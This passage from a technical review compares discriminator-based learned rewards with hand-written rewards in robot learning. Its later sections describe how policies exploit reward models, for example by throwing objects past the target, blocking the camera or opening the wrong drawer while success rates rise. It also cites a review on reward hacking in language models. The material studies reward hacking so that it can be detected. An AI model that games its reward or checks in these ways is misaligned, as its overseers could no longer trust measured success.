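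In three tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the robot had to move an object from a counter into a cabinet. SVM reached about 90% success, while none of the other methods improved the policy. SVM also worked with π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters that takes images and instructions as input. On four tasks where π0 started at 10% to 30% success, SVM reached 90% in about half as many steps as the outcome reward alone.

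The real-robot tests are the most relevant to the worry about luck, because a physical arm doesn't behave exactly the same way each time. The three tasks were to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, and a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. SVM succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on each task. The robot failed to learn two of them with the outcome reward alone. Each measurement used 20 attempts, so 16 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The difference between learning a task and not learning it is therefore more convincing than the exact percentages.

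The LIBERO comparison also included SORS, SASR, RND's novelty bonus and a version of GAIL that used the outcome reward. Another baseline, GVL, used a vision-language model to estimate progress from shuffled video frames, though Tsao and colleagues had the resources to run it only with DSRL. SVM did better than all of them. The GAIL variant is the most informative comparison because it used the same network but took its positives only from the initial episodes. If the starting policy succeeds 5% of the time, 20 episodes contain about one success. SVM's advantage over this variant suggests that adding new successes matters. None of the baselines was a hand-written dense reward, so the experiments don't show whether a good one would have worked as well.

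When the agent was trained from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, SVM and ordinary GAIL performed almost identically on two Robomimic benchmark tasks. Both did better than the outcome reward alone, even though GAIL was trained without it. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two methods performed alike because a new agent fails every time at first. Both discriminators therefore learn from nearly the same examples, with the demonstrations as positives and all the agent's early episodes as negatives.

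### Which parts of the method matter

Failed episodes were important as negative examples for the discriminator. On one Robomimic task, Tsao and colleagues replaced some of the negatives with successful episodes, which weakens the penalty for behaving like a failure. The agent learned more slowly as the share of successes among the negatives increased.

The exact reward formula mattered less. On seven LIBERO tasks, several other rewards that rise with the discriminator's probability all did better than the outcome reward alone, though the log-odds gave the most consistent results. The theorem also holds for many of these alternatives. Its proof mainly requires the lowest reward to go to steps that never occurred in a success.

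Training on equal numbers of positives and negatives made a small difference on average but was essential on three of the seven tasks. If the discriminator instead trains on steps in proportion to how often the agent succeeds and fails, it estimates the actual chance of success. When failures outnumber successes, this lowers the log-odds of every step, as with the unbalanced training set described earlier.

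Tsao and colleagues also tried three ways of using the same information without training the policy on the learned reward. They trained the policy to choose actions with the highest discriminator score, used the score to pick the best of 64 candidate actions, and, without a discriminator, trained the policy on the outcome reward while having it copy actions from successful episodes. All three did worse than SVM. A likely reason for the first two is that the discriminator's score compares actions one step at a time, whereas reinforcement learning also accounts for the rewards an action makes possible later.

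## How do discriminator rewards compare with hand-written rewards on the same tasks?

In the few studies that test both kinds of reward on the same tasks, the learned reward usually comes close to the hand-written one and sometimes does better. These studies don't isolate the effect of the discriminator very well, because the learned reward often used practice tasks or recorded motions that the hand-written one didn't. People also chose what the discriminator could observe and how heavily to weight its reward. In one study, those choices mattered almost as much as having a discriminator.

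### One discriminator for each stage

Mu and colleagues designed DrS to learn a reward once and reuse it on new objects. The method first trains an agent and the discriminators together on one set of objects. The designer then freezes the discriminators and uses them to train a new agent from scratch on different objects.

A few simple checks divide each task into stages. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up an object and hold it still at a goal position in mid-air. The arm starts in stage 0 and reaches stage 1 when both fingers press on the object, stage 2 when the object is within 2.5 cm of the goal, and stage 3 (success) when everything has stopped moving.

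Every stage before success has its own discriminator. The discriminator for stage k trains on episodes that got beyond stage k as positives and on the rest as negatives. An episode in which the arm grasps the object and then drops it is a positive for stage 0 and a negative for stage 1. The first discriminator can start learning from a grasp, long before the arm completes the task.

For arriving in a state s′ at stage k, the agent receives

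k + α tanh(D_k(s′))

Here D_k is the raw output of stage k's discriminator, which is the log-odds rather than the probability. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so rewards in stage k lie between k − α and k + α. The lowest reward in the next stage is k + 1 − α, which is higher than any reward in stage k as long as α is below 1/2.

Mu and colleagues used α = 1/3, so rewards range from 0.67 to 1.33 in stage 1 and from 1.67 to 2.33 in stage 2. If α were 0.8, the reward could be as high as 1.8 for holding the object and as low as 1.2 for having it at the goal, so the arm might do better by keeping the object away from the goal. The bound also limits the damage from a bad discriminator, because however wrong its output is for an unfamiliar state, the error in the reward is smaller than the one-point gap between stages.

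This ordering applies to single steps, so it favors finishing the task only if the episode continues after success. If the episode ended there, the arm would receive 3 once for finishing. Waiting in stage 2 would earn it at least 1.67 per step, which adds up to 8.3 even at the low discount factor of 0.8 that Mu and colleagues used, so the reward would have the same survival bias as −log(1 − D).

### How the reused rewards performed

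Mu and colleagues tested DrS on three families of simulated tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark. They compared it with the benchmark designers' hand-written dense rewards, using the same learning algorithm and five training runs for each reward.

| Task | Objects for learning the reward | New objects | Learned reward against the hand-written one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 74 | about 1,600 | Comparable |
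| Turn on a faucet | 10 | 50 | Comparable |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | Fell short |

The cabinet doors had the fewest training objects, which may be part of the reason for the weaker result.

A third reward was just the stage number k, without a discriminator. New agents trained on it had limited success in the time allowed. They used the same stage checks as the agents trained with DrS, so the difference in success comes from what the discriminators had learned.

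The learned reward saved the most labour on the cabinet doors, the one task family where it did worse than the hand-written reward. The hand-written reward had more than 20 constants to tune, and ManiSkill's designers told Mu and colleagues that it had taken them over a month. The stage checks took seven lines of code and one constant, which stayed at its default value.

DrS replaced some of that labour with other work. It needed a full training run on the practice objects. It can work without demonstrations, but the experiments used 100 to 200 per task family, all from an agent that had already been trained by reinforcement learning and so had also needed a reward.

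The choice of tasks also favoured dense rewards in general. Mu and colleagues left out cabinets with a single door because an agent easily learns from the sparse reward to open them by kicking the side of the door.

### Why a single stage and two other learned rewards failed

Single-stage DrS compares successful episodes with failed ones, much as success visitation matching does. On the pick-and-place task, this version reached a success rate similar to full DrS while the discriminator was still learning, but the frozen reward then failed to train a new agent. The same happened when Mu and colleagues combined GAIL's reward with the stage numbers. An agent's success while its discriminator is still learning is therefore weak evidence that the finished discriminator can train another agent.

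GAIL's failure is expected because its discriminator converges to 1/2, a problem the single-stage discriminator doesn't have. Mu and colleagues argue that dividing a task into stages makes a good dense reward easier to learn because each stage is shorter than the whole task. The result doesn't contradict the good performance of success visitation matching, which keeps updating its discriminator and never has to train a new agent from scratch on new objects.

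The exact choice of stages mattered less than having several. With two stages instead of three, new agents still learned, though more slowly. Loosening the threshold for being "at the goal" from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm made little difference. However, adding up the outputs of all the discriminators worked much worse than using only the current stage's output.

Two earlier methods for learning a reward, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, had no success on any of the three task families. VICE-RAQ trains a classifier to tell success states from the other states the agent visits. Mu and colleagues gave it unlimited success checks, but it failed even on the objects used in training. They suspect it failed because, as mentioned earlier, such a classifier gives little guidance far from success.

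ORIL learned from whole episodes, comparing successful recordings with random behaviour, but it never updated its classifier on the new agent's behaviour. Mu and colleagues conclude that the classifier overfitted the recordings and that the agent exploited the classifier's errors.

VICE-RAQ and ORIL did not use the stage checks, and DrS couldn't train new agents without them. DrS's lead over the two methods may therefore come as much from the checks as from its choice of positive and negative examples.

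### Dog motion in place of 13 style terms

A reward for walking at the right speed doesn't specify how a robot should walk. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the A1, to move and turn at commanded speeds. When rewarded only for matching those speeds, the robot learned to vibrate its legs violently against the ground. This motion matched the commanded speeds accurately, but it relied on errors in the simulator's physics and could have damaged a real robot.

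Designers usually prevent such behaviour with extra terms. The hand-written reward in this study had 13, including penalties for bouncing, large torques, collisions and sudden changes of action, and a bonus for long steps. Their weights ranged from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 10 for exceeding a joint's limits.

Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, a method from computer animation called *adversarial motion priors*, or AMP. The dog paced, trotted, cantered and turned in place. After converting its movements to the robot's proportions, they trained the discriminator to output 1 for a pair of successive states from the dog and −1 for a pair from the robot. The style reward is

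max[0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²]

where D is that output. The best possible output is (P − Q)/(P + Q), so a movement that is equally common in both sets has D = 0 and earns 0.75. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the reward for following the command. The style reward is never negative, and the resulting survival bias suits a robot that mustn't fall.

The table shows the robot's average speed and its *cost of transport*, which is the motors' power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy to travel the same distance.

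| | 0.4 m/s commanded | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with learned style reward | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed with hand-written style reward | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed with no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost with learned style reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost with hand-written style reward | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost with no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

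The learned reward cut the cost of transport by between 21% and 32% compared with the hand-written one. On average, the robot walked 0.06 m/s too slowly with the learned reward and 0.06 m/s too fast with the hand-written one. The slower walking doesn't explain the energy saving, because the highest cost of transport with the learned reward was below the lowest with the hand-written one.

The dog data probably explains much of the difference. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot picked up energy-efficient movements that evolution had given dogs. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot changed from a pace to a canter, as a dog might. The 13 hand-written terms contained no information about how dogs move and didn't penalize energy use directly. Their penalty on torque had a weight of only 0.00001, so a designer who cared about energy could have penalized its use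 more heavily.

The dog recordings also helped by providing starting poses for training episodes with AMP. This gives an agent experience of the middle of a stride before it can get there by itself.

A fairer test would have compared the discriminator with a hand-written reward based on the same recordings, such as one that measures how far the robot's pose is from the dog's. This study didn't include such a reward, but later work on animated characters did.

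### A discriminator in place of a weighted sum

*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) compares a discriminator with DeepMimic, a standard hand-written reward for making a simulated character copy a recorded motion. At every moment, DeepMimic computes five errors between the character and the matching frame of the recording, including errors in joint rotations, joint velocities, and the positions of the hands and feet. It converts each error to a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The designer has to choose the five weights, five constants that set how quickly the scores fall as the errors grow, and a further weight for each joint.

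The new method, ADD, gives a discriminator a single list of the differences between the character and the recording. The negative examples are the lists that the current policy produces. The only positive example is a list of zeros, which represents perfect tracking. The policy receives the reward −log(1 − D), as in GAIL.

The discriminator learns the error weights that a person would otherwise set by hand. Suppose the character already copies the joint angles well but drifts to the left. The joint-angle entries are then close to zero in both the positive and the negatives, so they no longer help the discriminator tell the two apart. It has to rely on the drift instead, so the reward now depends mostly on correcting it. Zhang and colleagues saw this shift in a small experiment in which a network had to learn a curve that oscillates faster and faster. Once the network fitted the slow part,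 the discriminator gave more weight to errors in the fast part.

With only one positive example, the discriminator could output 1 for exact zeros and 0 for everything else, which would give the policy no direction for improvement. A penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output prevents this.

AMP only requires the character's movements to resemble the recording overall, so the character can reorder or skip parts. ADD instead compares each moment with the corresponding frame of the recording. The table gives the average position error in metres for some of the motions. Each row is based on five training runs, except the last, which is based on one.

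| Motion | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|
| Double kong (a parkour vault over boxes) | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Cartwheel | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Backflip | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Walk | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Sideflip | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Roll | 0.115 | 0.152 |
| Run | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Over an hour of mixed motions | 0.029 | 0.028 |

Of the 13 single motions, ADD had the lower average error on seven and DeepMimic on five, and they tied on walking. ADD's largest gain was on the vault, where its character cleared the boxes, while DeepMimic's tripped on them and then ran in place.

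DeepMimic was less reliable than its averages suggest. On the cartwheel and backflip, about half of its training runs got stuck in a poor solution, while the others did well. ADD was more consistent. The last row of the table suggests that a hand-written reward can perform about as well as ADD when its constants are good. Zhang and colleagues tried six sets of constants for DeepMimic on those mixed motions. One set did badly on every measure, and the set they chose came within a millimetre of ADD. ADD's main advantage on that dataset was needing less tuning.

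### Where the learned reward did worse

On the sideflip, the ADD policy learned to stand on the ground instead of doing the full flip. On the roll, it lay down and got up again. The position error barely reflects these failures. A character that doesn't complete the sideflip has an error of 0.145 m, close to DeepMimic's 0.138 m, so DeepMimic may not have copied the flip well either.

ADD failed differently on running. It matched the recording's joint velocities more closely than DeepMimic did, but its position error was more than ten times as large because the character ran well but in the wrong place. The position error is an average over the joints and the *root*, the point at the pelvis that gives the character's location. With about 14 joints, an average of 0.165 m could come from the root alone being 2.5 m out of place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the root's location accounts for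 only three entries in a long list, and that the penalty on steep changes keeps the discriminator from giving those three enough weight. With DeepMimic, a designer could raise the weight on one term.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that Zhang and colleagues switched off *pose termination* for every method. Pose termination ends an episode when the character strays too far from the recording. AMP can't use it because its policies don't follow the recording frame by frame, so leaving it on would have given DeepMimic and ADD an advantage. But both normally use it, and Peng (2025), who worked on all three methods, reports in *MimicKit* that it generally makes tracking much more accurate and more consistent between training runs.

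Pose termination works because the rewards are positive, and the survival bias they create helps here. A character that stands still when it should be flipping loses all the reward for the rest of the episode. Pose termination might fix some of DeepMimic's failed cartwheels and ADD's missing sideflip. The published comparison shows how the two rewards behave without this usual support, but is less useful for choosing between them in practice.

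With a similar amount of experience, ADD also took longer to train than DeepMimic, about 9 hours per motion compared with 6.5. The extra time matters little if ADD saves several rounds of tuning.

### Tests without any recorded motion

In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues removed the advantage of recorded data by giving the discriminator a list of differences from hand-chosen target values.

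The first task was Walker, a standard benchmark in which a two-legged figure has to run. The targets were a height of 1.2, an upright torso and a speed of 8. Zhang and colleagues scored both policies with the benchmark's hand-written reward. Over ten training runs, ADD averaged 0.691 and the policy trained directly on that reward averaged 0.705. The standard deviation was about 0.05 for each, so they effectively tied. This is a good result for ADD, since the other policy was trained on the same reward used for scoring.

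The second test used a simulated Go1, another four-legged robot, with 12 objectives. The baseline was a tuned version of the hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues also compared against. ADD followed commands for forward and sideways speed slightly less well than the baseline, but its robot kept its body steadier, moved more smoothly and lifted its feet higher. The hand-written reward produced short, shuffling steps.

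The two rewards didn't have quite the same objectives, however. ADD's included keeping the torso level, which had a weight of zero in the tuned hand-written reward, and limiting joint speed, which the hand-written reward also ignored. ADD's steadiness may therefore come partly from these extra objectives. Even so, the result suggests that a discriminator can balance a dozen objectives about as well as an experienced designer.

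Other researchers have started to use ADD for bodies that are harder to control. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) uses ADD as the tracking reward for a simulated human that moves by contracting muscles, again to avoid tuning the weights for different joints and body parts by hand.

### The same features and the same data

In *ADP*, the cleanest attempt to isolate the discriminator's effect, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to keep its balance after a push. They first used a simplified physical model of the robot to compute examples of walking, running and turning. From these they extracted the motion of the robot's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the forces on its feet, and whether each foot was touching the ground.

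One version of the reward used a discriminator, which compared short sequences of these features from the robot with sequences from the examples. Another used a formula that measured the distance between the robot's sequence and the average for each type of motion. Both used the same features and examples, and both were added to the same reward for following commands. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot stayed upright after a push that suddenly changed its speed by 3 m/s.

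| Reward added to the task reward | Stayed up |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Distance formula, physical features | 14.1% |
| AMP discriminator, joint positions and velocities | 73.4% |
| Discriminator, physical features | 91.4% |

The gap between 14.1% and 91.4% is far larger than any advantage in the other studies, and extra data can't explain it. But the distance formula seems to be a weak baseline. A foot is on the ground for only part of each stride. If the average covers the whole stride, it describes a foot that is always partly on the ground, so even a robot that walks properly is always some distance from it. A discriminator can learn that a foot is normally on the ground at some moments and in the air at others, and that the order matters.

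DeepMimic avoids this problem by comparing each moment with the matching frame of the reference motion, and the discriminator's advantage over it was much less one-sided. So the result supports using a discriminator when there is no matching frame, as after a push. It is weaker evidence about cases where a designer can write a good distance measure.

### What people still had to choose

None of these methods removes the designer. The table lists the main choices that people made for each learned reward.

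| Method | Examples or targets | What the discriminator observes | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrS | Practice objects, demonstrations and stage checks | The state after each step | α |
| AMP on the A1 | 4.5 seconds of dog motion | Two successive states | Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 |
| ADD | A recording, or a target for each objective | Differences in position, rotation and velocity, or from the targets | Strength of the penalty on steep changes |
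| ADP | Motions computed from a simplified model | Eight-step sequences of physical features | Weights of the reward terms |

These choices are often easier than writing a dense reward. Recording a dog for a few seconds takes less skill than balancing 13 penalties. But they still need care, and some of them are reward weights in another form. ADD's penalty on steep changes was 1 for most motions, 0.1 for a climbing motion and for the Go1, and 0.001 for Walker. ADD also did better than DeepMimic on both objectives when a character had to copy a motion while following steering commands, but to get this result, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the steering errors by 50 before giving them to the discriminator.

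For the Go1, people also chose thresholds below which torques and joint speeds didn't count as errors. A designer writing a reward by hand would have to make the same decisions.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the choice of features can matter. When they removed the feature that records whether each foot touches the ground, the share of successful trials fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. The share was 45.3% without angular momentum and 82.0% without the foot forces. All these versions had a discriminator and the same examples, but two of them did worse than AMP.

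The length of the sequence shown to the discriminator had a similar effect. The robot stayed up in 28.1% of trials with one step, 49.2% with four, 91.4% with eight and 33.6% with sixteen. Lee and colleagues argue that short sequences miss the timing of the robot's steps, while long ones exaggerate small timing differences between the simplified model and the real simulation. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of such a sharp peak. The 91.4% may be somewhat optimistic, because they chose eight steps after seeing that it did best on this kind of push. A designer with a new robot would have to search for the best length again, much as they would for the constants of a hand-written reward.

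## How do policies exploit a discriminator, and how does it show?

A policy exploits a discriminator by finding states that score highly although the task isn't getting done. Such states are easiest to find outside the discriminator's training data, where nothing has corrected its output. Retraining the discriminator on the policy's new behaviour removes many of these errors, but it can also make the reward uninformative, and the finished reward may fail to train another agent. The success rate is a poor alarm, because it can rise while the policy also does the wrong thing more often. (Survival and termination bias are a separate problem, since they need no error in the classifier.)

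### States outside the training data

Suppose the discriminator sees a single feature x, the distance the object has travelled as a fraction of the distance to the bin. In the failed episodes the object hardly moved, so x is near 0. In the successful ones it ended up at the bin, so x is near 1. Training might then produce log-odds of

10x − 5

A failure scores −5 and a success scores 5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3%. The classifier makes almost no mistakes on its training data or on new data of the same kind.

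Now the arm throws the object far past the bin, to x = 3. The log-odds there are 25, five times the score of a real success. No training example had x = 3, so the training objective did not push that score down. A policy that maximises the log-odds will throw the object as far as it can.

The conversion from probability to reward affects how much the policy gains by throwing. The reward −log(1 − D) also gives about 25 for the throw and 5 for the success. With log D, the success gets −0.007 and the throw almost zero, so throwing is only slightly better. Clipping the log-odds at 20, as in most tests of success visitation matching, still gives the throw four times the score of a success.

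If the discriminator retrains with the throws as negatives, a straight line no longer fits, because the score has to be low at 0, high at 1 and low again at 3. A curve can do this:

−5 + 15x − 5x²

The retrained discriminator gives −5 at x = 0 and x = 3, and 5 at x = 1. Its score now peaks at 6.25, at x = 1.5. The policy's best move is still to overshoot the bin, but by much less, and the gain over a real success has shrunk from 20 to 1.25. Another round of retraining would add the new overshoots to the negatives.

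Fu, Singh and colleagues tested how much this retraining matters in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018). Their method, VICE, trains a classifier with snapshots of the finished task as positives and keeps adding the current policy's states as negatives. The baseline classifier used the same positives, but it was trained only once, with states from a random policy as negatives, and then frozen. A third agent received the true binary reward, 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The tasks were to move a point through a small maze, to make a four-legged "ant" crawl to a goal 3 m away, and to push a cylinder to a goal with a robot arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

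| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These agents were supposed to be at the goal at every step. In a second version, they only had to reach it once, and the ant with the frozen classifier ended up 3.93 m from the goal on average, further away than it started.

That result looks like exploitation, but the distances alone can't prove it. A random policy hardly moves the ant, so the frozen classifier learned nothing about most of the ground. It may have given a high score to some wrong place, or it may have scored every place alike, leaving the ant to wander. The runs also varied a lot, with a spread of 1.56 around the 3.93. VICE also differs from the baseline in both its negatives and the form of its discriminator, which is the form AIRL uses.

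For the pusher, Fu and colleagues also compared VICE with a hand-engineered reward that penalised the distance from the cylinder to the goal plus a fifth of the distance from the arm to the cylinder. VICE did about as well. The hand-engineered reward requires the cylinder's exact position, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. VICE instead required 10,000 examples of success.

Final distances don't reveal what a policy did to earn its score, but recordings do. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, trained networks to predict the true reward from camera images and then trained policies on the frozen predictions. These networks weren't discriminators, but they had the same weakness outside their training data:

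- A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving.
- An arm that had to lift a toy banana dropped it and kept collecting a high reward, because its gripper was out of the camera's view.
- An arm that had to stack two cubes blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

The last two cases work the same way as the throw over the bin. The training images nearly always showed the gripper and the objects, so the network's output for an image without them was unreliable. Mu and colleagues attributed ORIL's failures in their tests to this kind of error.

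### Telling the sets apart by the wrong features

A discriminator can also classify nearly all of its training data correctly using features unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) used 100 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm lifting a red cube. The discriminator received only camera images. A second version of the task added two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green, to the table.

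"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares a strengthened version of GAIL with its own method, TRAIL. TRAIL penalizes the discriminator for distinguishing the first ten frames of the demonstrations from the first ten frames of the agent's episodes. Neither the demonstrator nor the agent has done much of the task in those frames, so anything that separates the two sets must be irrelevant to it. The agents never saw the true reward, which gave one point for each step with the cube lifted, up to 200. The table shows each method's approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training.

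| Method | Red cube only | With two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened GAIL | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 180 |

The blocks started in different places in each episode, and GAIL's discriminator had memorised their starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It could therefore classify any other arrangement as the agent's, whatever the arm was doing. If D is 0.01 for all of the agent's frames, the reward −log(1 − D) is about 0.01 for all of them, so the agent gets the same reward for lifting the cube as for leaving it on the table.

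Two further tests support this explanation. When Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, GAIL did much better. They also recorded 25 new demonstrations and kept them out of training. GAIL's discriminator gave the training demonstrations scores near 1 and the new ones scores below 0.5, so it classed competent human demonstrations as the agent's work. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets about the same.

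The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first, a cube in the air is a strong sign that a frame came from a person. Once the agent also lifts the cube, the discriminator can only tell its frames from the human ones by whatever still differs, such as the positions of the other blocks or the colour of the gripper. Randomly altering the images during training helped, but it can't solve the problem in general, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to judge whether the arm has lifted the right one.

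The agent can't choose where the blocks start, so it couldn't exploit this error and just received a useless reward. If the agent controls the irrelevant feature, the policy can exploit it directly. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how the policy may then settle in a part of the state space that corresponds to no meaningful behaviour. The arm that pushes every object to the left of the table would be an example.

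A policy can sometimes be partly successful even when its reward is useless, which makes the fault harder to notice. Żołna and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of 1 for every frame from a demonstration and 0 for every frame of their own, as a perfectly overfitted discriminator would give. With only the red cube on the table, these agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score, because their training data included the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, they made no progress.

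### When the agent's own successes count as failures

Discriminators rely on irrelevant features partly because GAIL labels everything the agent does as negative, even a perfect lift. This does no harm with unlimited data, because the discriminator settles at 1/2 once the agent matches the expert. But when there are only 50 recordings, a flexible network can still find some detail that distinguishes the expert's lifts from the agent's, and the training objective rewards it for doing so.

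Xu and Denil observed this with an arm that learned to lift the toy banana. They tested GAIL's discriminator on two fixed sets of recordings it had never trained on, one of expert successes and one of failures. It classified the failures correctly throughout. But as the agent improved, the discriminator increasingly classified the held-out expert successes as failures too, while still classifying its expert training recordings correctly.

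Their remedy treats the agent's episodes as *unlabelled*, a mixture of successes and failures in which nobody knows which is which. Suppose the agent has run 100 episodes and 40 of them succeeded. Ordinary training penalises the discriminator for high scores on all 100. The penalty should come only from the 60 failures, and although nobody knows which ones they are, their share of the penalty can be estimated:

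(1 − η) × penalty on failures = penalty on all agent episodes − η × penalty on expert episodes

Here η is the share of successes, 0.4 in the example, and each penalty is an average over its set. The last term is the penalty the expert episodes would receive if they were treated as negatives. It approximates the penalty on the agent's successes, which should look similar to the expert episodes. Subtracting it removes, on average, the discriminator's penalty for giving the agent's successes a high score. A flexible network can push the estimate below zero, which is impossible for a real penalty, so the method stops it at about zero.

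With η at 0.5, the corrected discriminator kept recognising the held-out expert successes. In lifting, the arm came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than with GAIL. In stacking, the corrected method fell short of the best possible performance but did far better than GAIL, whose discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. Both methods did well on the easier walking task.

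The designer has to supply η. If it is too low, the discriminator classifies everything as failure, and if it is too high, it classifies everything as success. Xu and Denil searched for a good value for each task and kept it fixed, using 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. They acknowledge that a fixed value isn't strictly correct, because the true value starts near zero and rises as the agent learns.

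Żołna and colleagues avoided some of the mislabelling more simply, by ending the agent's training episodes once the discriminator's scores had stayed high for ten steps in a row, so that few successes entered the negatives. This change strengthened the GAIL in the table above. Success visitation matching doesn't label successes as negatives, because it sorts episodes by the outcome reward, but it can label a bad action as positive when an episode succeeds by luck.

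### Rewards that can't train a second agent

A discriminator that trains alongside a policy is trained to penalize only the mistakes that policy makes. If the first policy never throws an object, the discriminator never gets a throw as a negative example. A new policy with random weights may throw the object early in training, and the already trained discriminator may give that throw a high score.

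McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They froze learned rewards, trained new agents on them from scratch, and measured how much true reward the new agents earned. The rewards were learned from comparisons rather than with a discriminator. As in SORS, a network learned to predict which of two stretches of behaviour was better, and it kept learning as the first agent improved. A program made the comparisons using the true reward.

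On the simulated Half-Cheetah, the first agent trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed at 2,000. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents trained on each reward. First agents with more training performed better, but the new agents trained on their rewards performed worse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the cause lies in the comparison data. An agent with a long training budget soon runs well, so nearly all the comparisons are between two good stretches of running. The network learns to tell good from excellent, but a new agent first needs a reward that ranks stumbling forward above lying on its back. Extra training didn't have the same effect in a small grid world.

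A second grid world shows the off-support problem more directly. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in one of them. The first agents mostly stayed in that room, so few comparisons involved the other one, and the network's scores for it were close to arbitrary. In some runs they were higher than any score in the rewarded room. Some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost no reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks instead of using one, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agents performed about the same under both designs, so evaluating only them would not have revealed the difference.

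In the DrS experiments, the frozen single-stage and GAIL discriminators failed the same test.

### Success and exploitation can rise together

Robotics researchers increasingly use large pretrained models to provide rewards. Given camera images and an instruction, such a model estimates how well the robot has carried out the instruction. It is usually frozen while the policy trains. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced one of these models, found that another, RoboReward, often gave its top score of 5 out of 5 in cluttered scenes when the robot handled an object other than the intended bowl. This led to many false successes during training.

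*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault in Robometer itself. The researchers told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They fine-tuned an existing policy on Robometer's score and, for comparison, on the simulator's measure of whether the middle drawer was open. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over five training runs for Robometer and the simulator's measure and three for RoboReward.

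| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the wrong one in 14.1%. Under Robometer, the success rate rose to about 27%, so someone who followed only that number would have concluded that training was working.

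The effect also appeared on a real robot. In 120 trials for each reward, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the true measure and 8.3% for the original policy. With so few trials, the 14-point gap between Robometer and the true measure could be from about 4 to 25 points.

Robometer would also have passed a standard accuracy check. If we pick one success and one failure at random, it gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer episode, the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure is high because in most failures the robot achieves very little, and any reasonable model gives those a low score.

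Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. This policy multiplies the original probability of each episode by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the episode's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all episodes, even if successful episodes score higher.

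On the original policy's episodes, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer episodes and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every episode gets the average score of its type and β is 0.5, the formula raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer episodes from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures become less common. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%. This β is only illustrative, but the success and wrong-drawer scores are so close that both types become more common unless the penalty is very weak (β below about 0.02).

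If the penalty is weak enough, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest. When wrong-object episodes score highest, they start to replace successes and the success rate falls, as Luo and colleagues saw in some of their other runs. The rise in both outcomes and the more familiar collapse in success therefore have the same cause.

### Plotting the learned reward against true success

The simplest way to look for exploitation is to plot the learned reward and the true success rate during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on language models, names three patterns that apply equally well to robots. In a *plateau*, the learned reward keeps rising while true performance stalls. In a *divergence*, true performance falls. In a *rebound*, early attempts at exploitation fail and stop, but later attempts succeed, so a designer who stops checking after the first recovery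 will miss the later exploitation.

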